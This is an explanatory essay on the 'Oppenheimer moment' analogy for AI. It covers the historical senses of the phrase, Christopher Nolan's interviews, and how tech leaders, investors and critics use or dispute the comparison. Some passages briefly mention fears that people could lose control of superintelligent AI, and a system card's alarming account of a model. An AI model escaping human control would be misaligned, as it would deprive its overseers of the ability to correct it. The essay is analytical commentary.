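# The "Oppenheimer moment" analogy for artificial intelligence

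## What is an "Oppenheimer moment", and what did Christopher Nolan say about AI?

An "Oppenheimer moment" is the point at which the makers of a powerful technology face responsibility for what it may do. The phrase alludes to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the American physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. It became common in discussion of artificial intelligence (AI) in the summer of 2023, when Christopher Nolan released his film *Oppenheimer* and told several interviewers that AI researchers were using the phrase about themselves. Nobody has settled which moment in Oppenheimer's life it refers to. There are at least five candidates, and they lead to quite different conclusions about what the people who build or govern AI should do.

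### The bomb and its makers

Physicists discovered in December 1938 that a uranium nucleus could split in two, and soon worked out that a chain reaction of such splits would release far more energy than any ordinary explosive. Fearing that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first, the US government set up the Manhattan Project, a secret programme that ran from 1942 to 1946. Oppenheimer, a theorist who had built up the physics department at Berkeley, ran the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where many of the leading scientists were refugees from the Third Reich. On 16 July 1945 they set off the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, in the Trinity test. The following month American bombers dropped one atomic bomb on Hiroshima and another on Nagasaki. Up to 200,000 people died, according to Michigan Public's *'Like it or not, we live in Oppenheimer's world'* (2023).

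After the war, some of the scientists were convinced that politicians did not understand what they now had. According to John Mecklin's (2023) introduction to an interview with Nolan, several of them, including Oppenheimer, argued for putting nuclear technology under an international authority, and a group of project veterans founded a magazine, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, to teach the public about nuclear weapons and energy. Oppenheimer was the first chair of its Board of Sponsors.

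### Five events behind one phrase

Some people use the phrase to mean the decision to go ahead. As Nolan tells it, the Los Alamos scientists could not completely rule out that the Trinity explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and they pressed the button anyway. He told Mecklin this was "the most dramatic situation in the history of the world". Michael Klare (2025), writing in *The Nation*, places the decision slightly earlier. Germany's defeat in May 1945 had removed the original reason for the bomb, and many atomic scientists opposed using it on Japan, yet Oppenheimer and the other leaders at Los Alamos sped up the work. Oppenheimer later explained that when you see something "technically sweet", you do it, and you argue about what to do with it only once it works. The blog post *the Oppenheimer Principle revisited* (2023) treats this as the motto of a whole technological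 culture. In this sense of the phrase, the time to act is before the test, and the people who can act are the ones running the project.

Most people probably think first of remorse. A couple of months after the bombings, Oppenheimer met President Truman in the Oval Office, troubled by what he had helped to make and by the prospect of nuclear war with the Soviet Union. Truman told him to stop worrying and, as Mathures Paul (2023) relates, called him a "cry-baby". The Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares reads the phrase this way in *AI's Oppenheimer moment?*, which focuses on the guilt Oppenheimer felt for the rest of his life. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, expressed similar remorse in May 2023, when he left Google and said that part of him regretted his life's work. But remorse comes after the fact, so researchers who claim this kind of Oppenheimer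 moment while still building the technology are predicting that they will feel remorse, and it is fair to ask why that prediction does not change what they do.

The analogy also concerns scientists' loss of control to the state. Michael Posner of NYU's Stern School of Business wrote in August 2026 that the Manhattan Project's scientists knew the risks better than anyone but felt powerless because they had no authority to set limits. An essay published by the investment firm a16z imagines Oppenheimer as the head of a private company, McBombalds, with two atomic bombs in stock. When the government wants to buy them for use on Japan, he replies that he and his board are not comfortable with attacks on cities. The scenario is absurd for 1945, when the government owned the bombs from the start, but much less so for AI, which private companies own and sell. Applied to AI, a phrase about a scientist's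 conscience therefore becomes one about whether a supplier may refuse the state.

Oppenheimer's campaigning after the war gives the phrase a more hopeful, or at least more practical, sense, in which scientists have a duty to speak up in public and governments are responsible for the remedy. He worked for international control and opposed the hydrogen bomb, a fusion weapon far more powerful than the bombs dropped on Japan. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can we become wisdom, the preserver of worlds?* (2023) discusses his efforts to contain the dangers he had helped to create. Scientific American's opinion piece *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger* argues that the United States ignored his warning of an arms race and "fired the starting gun", so this time Congress should pass broad regulation and the country should be willing to work with adversaries as well as allies.

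That campaign helped end Oppenheimer's career in government. In 1953 a former congressional aide told the FBI that he was a Soviet spy, and President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut him off from secret information. Oppenheimer contested the decision, but after 19 days of hearings in 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission stripped him of his security clearance. According to Mecklin, records of the hearing later made clear that his opposition to the hydrogen bomb had been key to the outcome. The US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the commission's decision only in December 2022, 55 years after his death. In *An 'Oppenheimer Moment' For The Progenitors Of AI* (2023), Nathan Gardels called this treatment of a dissenting scientist by his government "the other Oppenheimer moment". He feared that Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, might be treated similarly for urging cooperation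 with China.

### The phrase before the film

Neither Nolan nor the researchers he was quoting coined the expression. Quartz (2023) traces its first use about AI to a talk by Alan Cooper, an American software designer, in February 2018. The talk was the opening keynote of a design conference in Lyon, though Quartz places it in Australia. The conference programme lists it for 6 February under the title *The Oppenheimer Moment*. Cooper was speaking about technology products in general, and algorithms were one of his examples.

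Even in a single talk, Cooper seems to have used the phrase in two of its senses. Quartz quotes him describing an Oppenheimer moment as "that moment when you realize that your best intentions were subverted", such as when you find that your algorithm is racist although you are not. This sense is remorse, or something close to it. An attendee's report on the blog of the software firm Scott Logic (2018) has a different emphasis. It says Cooper compared the technology industry with Oppenheimer *before* the first bomb fell, when there was still a chance to defeat an evil while it was small and weak. He wanted designers to think of themselves as ancestors whose descendants would have to live with their work.

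By the spring of 2023, nuclear comparisons were common in discussions of AI. In May, more than 350 researchers and technology leaders signed a one-sentence statement, quoted by Radio Ecoshock, calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In June, according to Quartz, the historian Yuval Noah Harari used "Oppenheimer moment" to warn of an alien intelligence that would outgrow human beings. The phrase was therefore already in use when Nolan began to promote his film.

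### What Nolan said in 2023

AI does not come up in the earliest of his interviews that summer, and nothing he said there suggests that the film was really about AI. Mecklin interviewed him for the *Bulletin* in mid-May, and the magazine published the conversation on 17 July. Nolan traced his interest in Oppenheimer to growing up in England in the early 1980s, at the height of the campaign for nuclear disarmament, and to the story of the fear that the atmosphere might ignite, which he had already used in his previous film, *Tenet*. He said the new film was partly intended to restate the "unique and extraordinary danger of nuclear weapons". He was most frightened that politicians had begun to discuss small battlefield nuclear weapons as an acceptable option.

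Nolan's fullest remarks on AI came in a conversation with Maria Streshinsky for the July/August issue of *WIRED*, online by 21 June. She told him that people around her kept comparing the present with the mid-1940s. "It's not the same. But it's the best analogy", he said, for the danger of releasing a new technology without thinking, though he added that the bomb remained in a class of its own. He also pointed to a difference that later retellings tend to omit. The atomic scientists told the government that fission was a fact of nature, which somebody was bound to find and nobody could hide. Nolan thought it would be very hard to say the same of AI, and if he is right, its builders cannot use that argument to excuse their work.

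Most of the *WIRED* interview concerns responsibility. Nolan said that companies already used algorithms to avoid answering for what they did, and that AI would let them do more of it. He thought the biggest danger was that people would "attribute these godlike characteristics to it and therefore let ourselves off the hook". He compared this to making false idols, where people mould something in their own image and then credit themselves with divine powers for having done it. He also summarised a newspaper article's argument that OpenAI had found the best sales pitch in the world by calling its own product dangerous. He believed the danger was real, but thought it lay in what he called the abdication of responsibility. He insisted that AI was a tool and that whoever uses a tool has to answer for it.

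Nolan was also sceptical of an international agency, the remedy that the nuclear analogy most readily suggests. When Streshinsky raised the idea, he called a company's request for regulation "the oldest political trick", arguing that technology companies know that elected officials cannot understand the subject. He doubted that the methods used to control nuclear weapons would work for AI. Building the first bombs took a huge industrial effort and, as he recalled from his research, something like 500,000 people, which is why it is still easy to spot a country that is trying to build them. "I don't think any of this applies to AI", he said. Oppenheimer had thought that scientists should work out how to regulate the new power and had tried to do it from inside the establishment, but, Nolan said, "he still got crushed".

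Nolan sounded more open to regulation over lunch with the *Financial Times* about a week later. Christopher Grimes, in *Director Christopher Nolan* (2023), reports him saying that AI experts had described the present as their own Oppenheimer moment. Nolan then drew a parallel with arms control, saying that nations had resisted Oppenheimer's proposals because they feared for their sovereignty, and that technology companies now operate across borders in a way that makes it hard for any one state to regulate them. He still said that "clearly this is something that needs to be regulated". This is roughly consistent with what he told *WIRED*, since a person can think regulation is necessary and also distrust the motives of the companies asking for it.

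The phrase then appeared in Nolan's remarks to Fox News Digital in mid-July. Caroline Thayer, in *'Oppenheimer' director Christopher Nolan says AI in film carries 'responsibilities'* (2023), quotes him on researchers who look back through Oppenheimer's story and ask "what could have been done differently?" But the headlines came from a panel in New York after a preview at the Whitby Hotel. Quartz dates the panel to Monday 17 July. A photograph in *Director Chris Nolan warns of AI reaching its 'Oppenheimer moment'* (2023), published by the Chinese broadcaster CGTN, is dated Saturday 15 July, the eve of the Trinity anniversary. That date fits the account by Josh Weiss, a reporter who was there, in *AI Innovators Are in the Middle of Their Own "Oppenheimer Moment"*. Chuck Todd of NBC's *Meet the Press* moderated. Nolan was joined by Kai Bird, co-author of the biography on which the film was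 based; Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos; and the physicists Carlo Rovelli and Kip Thorne.

Todd asked whether people would keep re-examining Oppenheimer. Nolan said he hoped so. He said leading AI researchers "literally refer to this – right now – as their Oppenheimer moment" and look to history to learn what scientists owe the world when their inventions may have unintended consequences. Todd asked whether Silicon Valley really thought that way, and Nolan answered, "They say that they do and that's helpful". Weiss adds that Nolan said he had no easy answers and offered the story only as a cautionary tale.

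Nolan's most widely repeated word from that evening was "terrifying", often quoted without what it referred to. CGTN reported him as warning that the AI boom is terrifying. *Christopher Nolan warns that AI is reaching an 'Oppenheimer moment'*, by Hollie Geraghty, gives a longer version taken from *Variety*. In it, he complains that companies, and people in his own business, talk about algorithms without understanding them and refuse to take responsibility for the results. He found the same refusal terrifying when applied to AI. His warning about nuclear weapons was also about responsibility. He expected AI systems to enter defence and eventually to be in charge of nuclear arms, and he foresaw doom if people treated such a system as separate from the person who programs it and puts it to use. He concluded that people must answer for "what they do with the tools that they have".

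When Nolan spoke, Hollywood screenwriters had been on strike since May, and the actors' union had called its own strike two days before the panel. Euronews (2023) reported that the writers wanted a ban on using AI to write and rewrite scripts. Nolan said the labour disputes and the worries about AI were "all ultimately born from the same thing", the duty to stay accountable when you innovate. He also told the panel that AI was already a powerful tool for visual effects. He had spoken enthusiastically to *WIRED* about what machine learning could do in that field, while noting that it raised serious questions about artists' rights.

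Nolan never named the researchers he was quoting or said how many there were. The claim is a film director's report, made while he had a film about Oppenheimer to promote, of private conversations with people who presumably knew the film's subject. It is good evidence that some researchers talked this way to him, but weak evidence about the field. Other writers soon drew more from it than it supports. Project Ploughshares inferred that AI researchers recognise some responsibility for how others use their work. Gardels described the scientists as "fearing the destructive potential of their creation", and Quartz called them petrified, but in the quotations these writers give, Nolan talks about responsibility and guidance and doesn't mention fear. He described the researchers as asking what inventors owe the world, while his own complaint was mostly about whoever deploys a system and then blames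 it.

He repeated the line on the radio programme *Fresh Air*, which Michigan Public carried in August. He described the film's central shift as the one from the success of the Trinity test to the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which places joy at a technical triumph beside the horror of its use. In November he accepted an award in Washington from a scientists' organisation that Oppenheimer helped found, and argued briefly on stage with the Republican senator Todd Young over AI regulation. Ross Andersen interviewed him the next day for *The Atlantic*, in *Christopher Nolan on the Promise and Peril of Technology*. Nolan described Oppenheimer as an ethical man capable of "mental gymnastics", who seems to have persuaded himself that people would not understand the bomb until somebody used it. Asked why he had never made a film about AI, he said that his brother had explored it at length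 in two television series, and that *2001: A Space Odyssey* had more or less covered everything there was to say.

### Nolan on AI in 2026

Three years later, Nolan was president of the Directors Guild of America and was promoting *The Odyssey*, and he talked about AI chiefly as a filmmaker. In July 2026 he said it was arriving at "exactly the wrong time" for Hollywood, and he took young audiences' rejection of it as proof (Benjamin Lindsay, *Christopher Nolan Says AI Is Hitting at 'Exactly the Wrong Time'*, 2026). In an interview with the French YouTuber Hugo Décrypte, he called AI "a Trojan horse that everybody knows the Greeks are inside" and said the horse was made of glass (Film News, 2026). He said he had never seen the public reject a fast-moving technology so completely. He thought this suspicion was healthy and should extend to "the motives of the people giving it to us".

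## Why are the heads of AI companies compared to Oppenheimer?

The heads of AI companies are compared to Oppenheimer partly because some people in the industry made the comparison first. Sam Altman likened OpenAI to the Manhattan Project in 2019, four years before Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer*, and Geoffrey Hinton used to quote Oppenheimer when people asked about the dangers of his work. Journalists, executives and investors have since used the comparison to argue variously for slowing AI down, for building it faster and for putting the state in charge of it.

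### The industry's own version

Altman made his remark over dinner with Cade Metz, a *New York Times* reporter. He said the wartime effort to build the bomb had been on OpenAI's scale, with "the level of ambition we aspire to". He also paraphrased Oppenheimer: "Technology happens because it is possible." The *Times* did not print the comparison until March 2023. *Tech giant Sam Altman compares powerful AI research to dawn of nuclear warfare* (Fox Business, 2023) noted that by then more than 2,000 people had signed a letter asking AI labs to pause their most advanced work for at least six months.

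Neither remark expresses remorse. Altman was talking about scale, and he seems to have been thinking of the Manhattan Project as an achievement. His paraphrase also changes Oppenheimer's meaning. Oppenheimer had said that scientists find the deep things in science because it was possible to find them, which is a claim about discovery. Altman applied the idea to technology, which somebody has to decide to build and pay for. Nolan's doubt that AI's builders could call their work a fact of nature also applies to Altman's paraphrase.

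When people asked Hinton how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he used to answer with Oppenheimer's remark about going ahead with whatever is "technically sweet". *'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (Metz, 2023) reports that he no longer says that. It was never a very good reply to a moral question, because it describes a temptation without justifying giving in to it. By May 2023 Hinton was consoling himself with "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. He is the researcher people most readily cast as a repentant Oppenheimer, but he had spent decades trying to keep his distance from the military. In the 1980s he left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada because he was reluctant to take Pentagon money, and he remains deeply opposed to what he calls "robot soldiers".

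Many people at the leading labs think a superintelligent AI might destroy civilisation, yet they keep trying to build it. To explain why, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita turned to Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) examines the reasons that Leo Szilard, Edward Teller, Niels Bohr, Oppenheimer and others had for carrying on, and finds them "eerily similar" to what AI developers say today. He concludes that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will almost certainly build it. One case is limited support for that conclusion, and he himself calls the bomb perhaps the only precedent that sheds light on the matter. He also points out that the bomb has not wiped out humanity so far and has plausibly made another world war less likely, so the precedent does not settle whether building superintelligence would end in catastrophe.

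### Altman as the Oppenheimer of the age

The most direct version of the comparison is the headline of a September 2023 New York Magazine profile, *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age*. The profile contains little about Oppenheimer, and its case for the parallel rests mostly on things Altman had said. He had pointed out to reporters that he and Oppenheimer shared a birthday, and had told Metz that technology happens because it is possible. In the spring of 2023, he toured 25 cities in 22 countries, where he spoke in general terms about the danger AI posed to human existence but proposed a specific remedy, a regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was founded in 1957 to oversee nuclear technology.

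This last parallel is the strongest of the three. It matches Altman with the Oppenheimer of the late 1940s, who campaigned for international control. But the headline is nearly circular, since the magazine calls Altman an Oppenheimer largely because he had been calling himself one. Most of the article concerns his ambition, his money, his family and how far anyone should trust him. Two of Altman's own statements bear on the question of trust. In 2016 he said that if he were not involved, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. In 2023 he told the magazine that he sympathised a good deal with the view that work like OpenAI's ought to belong to the government.

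The profile quotes two critics of Altman's call for a new regulatory agency and makes no policy proposal of its own. Jathan Sadowski, a technology writer, thought the call was cynical because a company can safely ask for a complex new regulator if it knows that nobody will ever create one, and if somebody does, the company has already shaped it. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who checks safety procedures for drones and large nuclear plants, objected that Altman never specified what he was afraid of, when people using AI to design a virus, people using it to launch nuclear weapons, and AI itself turning on people would each need a different remedy. She wanted existing regulators to deal with AI wherever people use it, such as under aviation rules in aircraft and under copyright law where developers train on copyrighted work. She also doubted that a company unable to stop its system from discriminating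 against Black people could stop it from destroying humanity.

Gardels, the editor of *Noema*, believed Altman's campaign was sincere. After Altman gave a speech to AI scientists in Beijing in June 2023, Gardels worried that the US government would do to him what it did to Oppenheimer in 1954. Altman said in the speech that China had some of the best AI talent in the world and that controlling advanced systems would take the best minds from everywhere. Gardels thought a Chinese scientist who responded would run the same risk at home. He wanted the US and Chinese governments to deal with each other directly, and considered the Biden administration's initiatives too limited because they included only democracies.

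His argument does not depend on believing that AI could kill everyone. He devotes much of the article to the views of Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and several colleagues, who consider extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely and worry more about surveillance, manipulation, lost jobs and military misuse. An arms race would make most of those problems worse too. However, the article was wrong about which dispute would arise. Anthropic clashed with Washington in early 2026 over what the American military could do with its models.

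### Karp's case for building weapons

Alexander Karp, chief executive of Palantir, a data-analysis company that works with the US Department of Defense, drew nearly the opposite lesson to Gardels. *Our Oppenheimer Moment* (Karp, 2023), an opinion piece that the *New York Times* ran four days after the film opened, begins with Oppenheimer's "technically sweet" remark, which Hinton had recently stopped quoting. Karp presents the remark as a sign of Oppenheimer's "bias toward action and inquiry". He also mentions Oppenheimer's remorse, quoting his 1947 statement that the physicists had "known sin". But Karp uses "Oppenheimer moment" to mean the decision whether to go ahead, which he thinks computer scientists now face, and he argues that they should.

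Karp accepts that fears about AI are "not unjustified", and he wants engineers and regulators to limit the ability of AI programs to connect themselves to power grids, defence networks and air traffic control. But he opposes a halt because, he writes, America's adversaries will not stop to debate the merits of military AI, so hesitation will put the country at a disadvantage. He draws on the game theorist Thomas Schelling, who held that the power to hurt is a form of bargaining power. On this view, a country that can credibly threaten force has a stronger negotiating position, and lasting peace often depends on such a threat. Karp therefore criticises the engineers at Google and Microsoft who protested against military contracts in 2018 and 2019. He says many in Silicon Valley will write software to place advertisements but not software for the Marines, although they owe their fortunes to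 the country that the Marines defend.

Karp's argument has two weak points. First, he quotes Schelling as saying that violence must be *anticipated* to coerce anybody, but then describes AI's capabilities as "far less visible" than the bomb's. A threat that the other side cannot see or measure is a poor deterrent. Second, he closes with the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein and Szilard urged President Roosevelt to look into atomic weapons, and treats it as a model of swift action, but he leaves out the spring of 1945, when Los Alamos sped up even though Germany had surrendered. Including those months makes the story at least as much a warning that a weapons race can outlast its purpose as a model of swift action.

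Posner's *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* opens with the same letter and presents both the argument for winning the race and the deep concerns that the project's scientists had almost from the start. The opinion piece in Scientific American, which blames the United States for starting the last arms race, is further from Karp's position than Posner's article is. It argues that Congress should use the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as a guide and focus first on the communities AI is most likely to harm.

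Karp acknowledges that Palantir "has a stake in this debate", and American and allied agencies use its software to select targets and plan missions. He writes that the interests of the company and the country are "fundamentally aligned". That may be true, but the head of a defence contractor would probably believe it either way. Two years later, Karp no longer used the comparison to describe a moral crossroads. In an essay accompanying *The Technological Republic* (2025), the book he wrote with his Palantir colleague Zamiska, he treated the Manhattan Project as a model and called for a new one that would join the government with the technology companies.

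### Losing control, and to whom

In one scene of the film, the scientists watch the military take the bombs away after the Trinity test. Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, told *TIME* in 2025 that this is when the builders "realize they're losing control over their creation", and that some chief executives were beginning to feel the same (Pillay, 2025, *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*).

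The parallel is loose. In the film the scientists lose control of the bomb to the army, whereas Tegmark mainly fears that people will lose control of superintelligent systems to the systems themselves, which he thinks we should regard as a new species. He sees the state more as a source of protection. He says AI companies currently face fewer safety standards than sandwich shops, and he hopes the national security establishment will insist on such standards once it takes the threat seriously. He hopes the first will make companies demonstrate how they plan to keep their models under control.

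It is also hard to tell how many executives feel what he describes. The ones Pillay quotes sound more burdened by their control than worried about losing it. Demis Hassabis said the field's leaders carried a huge amount of responsibility, "probably too much". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said almost every decision he made was balanced on a knife edge, because moving too fast risked losing control of AI and moving too slowly might let authoritarian countries win.

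Altman made the comparison again, more darkly, in July 2025 on the comedian Theo Von's podcast. Benzinga's *Sam Altman Compares OpenAI To The Manhattan Project* reports him saying that there are moments in science when a group of people look at what they have created and ask, "what have we done?" He was referring to the scientists who watched the first atomic test. The gloomiest version of the interview comes partly from editing. The headline of Windows Central's *Sam Altman is afraid of OpenAI's GPT-5 creation* (2025) combines separate remarks, so that Altman appears to say that the Manhattan Project "feels very fast, like there are no adults in the room". In the article itself, "very fast" describes OpenAI's forthcoming model GPT-5, and "no adults in the room" describes the oversight of AI in general.

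Altman also offered Von a "less dramatic example", the transistor, which researchers invented a few years after the bomb. The two comparisons suggest very different policies, since governments built an international agency around nuclear technology, while companies put transistors into almost everything. Neither comparison led Altman to slow down. Lichtenberg (2025) recounts in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity* that when Von asked whether somebody should, Altman replied that AI was a race and that if OpenAI did not move quickly, someone else would. Hinton offered the same "normal excuse" as he was leaving, whereas Altman offered it as a reason to stay in the race.

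Klare, in *Trump's AI Deregulation Is His Oppenheimer Moment* (2025), defines the moment as a time when "senior officials", rather than scientists, release a potentially cataclysmic technology without knowing the consequences or first adopting rigorous safeguards. His historical example is the decision at Los Alamos to speed up work on the bomb after Germany's defeat, and his present-day example is President Trump. In January 2025 Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required companies to test their advanced models for failures. In July he released an AI Action Plan and promised that the United States would win the AI race. Klare thinks that Trump and the industry's leaders, like the heads of Los Alamos, knew that rivals would soon catch up and went ahead anyway. He wants the public to demand safeguards before AI does damage on the scale of Hiroshima.

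Klare's choice of Oppenheimer is a little odd. By Klare's own definition, an American president is a closer match for Truman, who could decide whether to use the bomb, than for Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that developed it. The difference changes who has to act. Scientists can speak out or refuse to work, but if the decision is the president's, the remedy has to come through politics.

### The bomb as private property

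In March 2026, after Anthropic had refused to give the US government unrestricted military use of its models, Erik Torenberg of a16z recalled the Oval Office scene in the film *Oppenheimer*. In it, Truman tells Oppenheimer that people in Hiroshima care who dropped the bomb, not who built it. Torenberg was struck that everyone in the story assumes the government will decide how to use the weapon.

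Torenberg imagines a private company, McBombalds, with two atomic bombs in stock. He puts the reader in Truman's place in mid-1945, facing an invasion of Japan with projected casualties in the millions. The company's Oppenheimer will not sell the bombs for "all lawful military uses". He offers a demonstration somewhere uninhabited, or a bomb with a kill switch that disarms it near a population centre, while the company keeps its own arsenal and can turn the switch off. These terms parody Anthropic's conditions, and Torenberg presents Anthropic's side of the dispute only through this parody. He concludes that if Amodei is right to liken AI to a nuclear weapon, then Amodei already has one, and the remaining choice is "only whom to entrust" with it. Torenberg argues that anyone who objects to the government has to explain why somebody else deserves that power, and that until then "America is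 all we have".

Torenberg identifies a real difficulty for Anthropic. A company that describes its product as a possible danger to civilisation cannot easily treat the use of that product as an ordinary matter of contract. But his argument works only on the strongest version of the nuclear analogy, and it considers only control by the company or by the American government. Oppenheimer preferred international control, and Torenberg mentions only in passing that Oppenheimer and Truman disagreed about international policy at their meeting. He does acknowledge that the right answer to the McBombalds question is not obvious and that the US government will not always be the most responsible steward of an invention.

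His employer, a16z, is a venture capital firm that manages funds with holdings in AI companies, so it stands to gain or lose from how Washington treats the industry and which suppliers the military chooses. In its standard disclaimer, the firm attributes such essays to their writers rather than to itself.

Six months later, Scott Galloway, a marketing professor and podcaster, used almost the same device to reach a different conclusion. In *Oppenheimer, Inc*, Galloway (2026) asks whether anybody in 1946 would have let Oppenheimer raise money from the investment firm Sequoia Capital and start selling nuclear weapons to the United Arab Emirates and Procter & Gamble. Galloway's fictional company will sell to anyone, whereas Torenberg's refuses a sale. Galloway objects that a few people collect the profit while the public carries the risk. He does not want to stop AI, and he praises a system at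 the Cleveland Clinic that helped cut the hospital's deaths from sepsis by 41%. He wants the state to regulate AI companies, whereas Torenberg wants the state to be free to use what those companies make.

Galloway wrote during a public argument about slowing AI down, and by then the lab leaders had changed their positions. Amodei was calling for slower development. Altman, who had told Von a year earlier that someone else would move if OpenAI did not, now supported "pacing" it. He expected the shift towards safety to have downsides but thought they were worth accepting to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, whose company sells the chips that AI developers need, disagreed with slowing down. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits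 to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes him as advising, "Run as fast as you can."

Galloway compared founders who discover the danger of AI after becoming billionaires to Dr Frankenstein begging for help with his monster while making more. The comparison is harsh on anyone who changes their mind, since it would rule out every warning from a successful founder. It is more convincing when applied to founders who warn of the danger but keep building at the same pace.

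In August 2026, Posner compared the scientists and engineers who work for these people to Manhattan Project scientists who felt powerless to set limits. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, an opinion piece published by Common Dreams on 4 December 2026, draws the opposite lesson from the same group, that scientists have considerable influence and with it a profound moral and political responsibility. Both readings can be true, because a physicist at Los Alamos could rightly feel powerless alone, while the laboratory as a whole could not have built a bomb without its physicists.

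## Does the comparison glamorize the people who build AI?

The comparison can glamorize the people who build AI, although this is a weaker objection than the comparison's critics tend to suppose. They make three claims: that likening AI to the atomic bomb advertises AI as world-changing, that the comparison casts executives as tragic geniuses, and that it makes the technology look unstoppable, as if the public had to leave it to the people who make it. Each claim is truer of some people who make the comparison than of others, and none of them establishes whether AI is dangerous.

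### Warnings as advertising

According to the hype objection, AI companies that warn of catastrophe are advertising the power of their products. Critics came close to saying this before Nolan's film opened. Goudarzi (2023) covered the extinction statement for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 30 May, the day it came out. She asked why anyone would release and keep improving a technology they feared so gravely. She also quoted a tweet by Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, who said that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias. Everyone else, Bender wrote, "should make like Scooby-Doo and remove their mask". (In the cartoon, the monster usually turns out to be a crook in a costume.) In another tweet, quoted in PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry*, she called the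 list of signatories "a wall of shame". The AI researcher Sasha Luccioni, quoted in Vice's *AI CEOs say AI poses risk of extinction*, saw the statement as a way for companies like OpenAI to divert attention from data consent and the legality of their systems.

Bender and Luccioni accused the companies of changing the subject, which companies could do without expecting to sell anything. Vice's *The People Building AI with 'Existential Risk' Are Really Not Getting 'Oppenheimer'*, from July 2023, makes the advertising charge more explicitly. It argues that the chief executives behind "word calculators like ChatGPT" want people to believe, without evidence, that language models are an achievement on a par with the bomb. If the public, investors, politicians and generals came to think so, "it would be very good for the CEOs". The article's main example is Alexander Karp's opinion piece in the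 *New York Times*, which included a graph plotting AI models against bombs, with 50,000 kilotons of explosive corresponding to 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In response, Vice pointed out that the Soviet test of 1961 produced a fireball five miles wide and could have caused third-degree burns 62 miles away, whereas ChatGPT could not write an article about Star Wars without filling it with errors.

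The "word calculator" jibe and Goudarzi's remark that language models "aren't very good at innovating" are both out of date. By late 2026 AI systems were proving conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations and finishing software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. But the complaint about Karp's graph still holds, because kilotons measure destructive power and parameters measure only the size of a program. The point about incentives also holds, since an executive can gain from the comparison with the bomb whether or not it is accurate, and probably gains more now that it sounds less absurd.

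Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) describes the incentive more soberly. When executives stress how powerful and dangerous AI is, they imply that only a handful of firms can be trusted to make it. If this is advertising, it is aimed at investors, because it helps with fundraising but frightens customers. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters, only 26% viewed AI positively.

Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) gives a more specific example. AI companies voluntarily publish "system cards", which describe a model's training, failures and safety breaches. In its card for GPT-4, OpenAI tells an alarming story about the model but leaves out people's prompts and interventions. Public speakers such as Yuval Noah Harari have repeated accounts of this kind, and the essay suggests that a frightening card may be "the best advertising money can't buy". Anyone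 can check the omission, so it is better evidence than a general suspicion, but it does not prove why OpenAI left those details out.

### Who warns, and who doesn't

The largest technology companies have mostly played down the dangers of AI, which is not what one would expect if talk of extinction helped sell it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *WIRED* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who has perhaps profited more than anyone from the boom, told the *New Yorker* that AI was no different from how microwaves work. In 2014, according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

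Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, an early attempt to impose binding safety rules on AI developers. Their opposition is hard to reconcile with the view that the warnings were a ploy to bring in regulation, or with taking every company's concern at face value.

This evidence refutes the theory that the industry as a whole invented the danger, but it does not clear Sam Altman. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023 he told an interviewer that he did not think everyone would go extinct. He may have been sincere and changed his mind, or become more careful about what he said as he acquired investors and lawyers. He may also have used the fear to attract money and engineers, then dropped it when he no longer needed them. In June 2015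 he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but "in the meantime, there'll be great ...", a remark that fits either explanation.

Many of the people who warn about AI have no product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left his job at Google. Yoshua Bengio, the most cited scientist in the field, has started a nonprofit safety research initiative called LawZero, which he discussed with the Center for Humane Technology. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists philosophers, climate scientists and nuclear scientists among the statement's signatories, and in it the organisers compare the growing concern to early discussions about atomic energy. So the nuclear analogy did not come only from company heads. Academics and campaigners have reputations and grants to protect, but that is a much smaller stake than a share in OpenAI.

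A week after Goudarzi's story criticised AI's creators for raising the alarm about their own systems, Mike Laws asked the *Bulletin*'s editor, John Mecklin, whether those creators were any different from the Manhattan Project veterans who founded the magazine. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), Mecklin replied that her story "merely noted" that AI was already causing problems and that some observers suspected the warnings were a distraction. He saw no inconsistency, since the magazine had always published conflicting views, and he pointed to an article co-written by its chief executive and headlined "AI Is the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century". He thought the warnings would be useful if they led governments to take the risks seriously.

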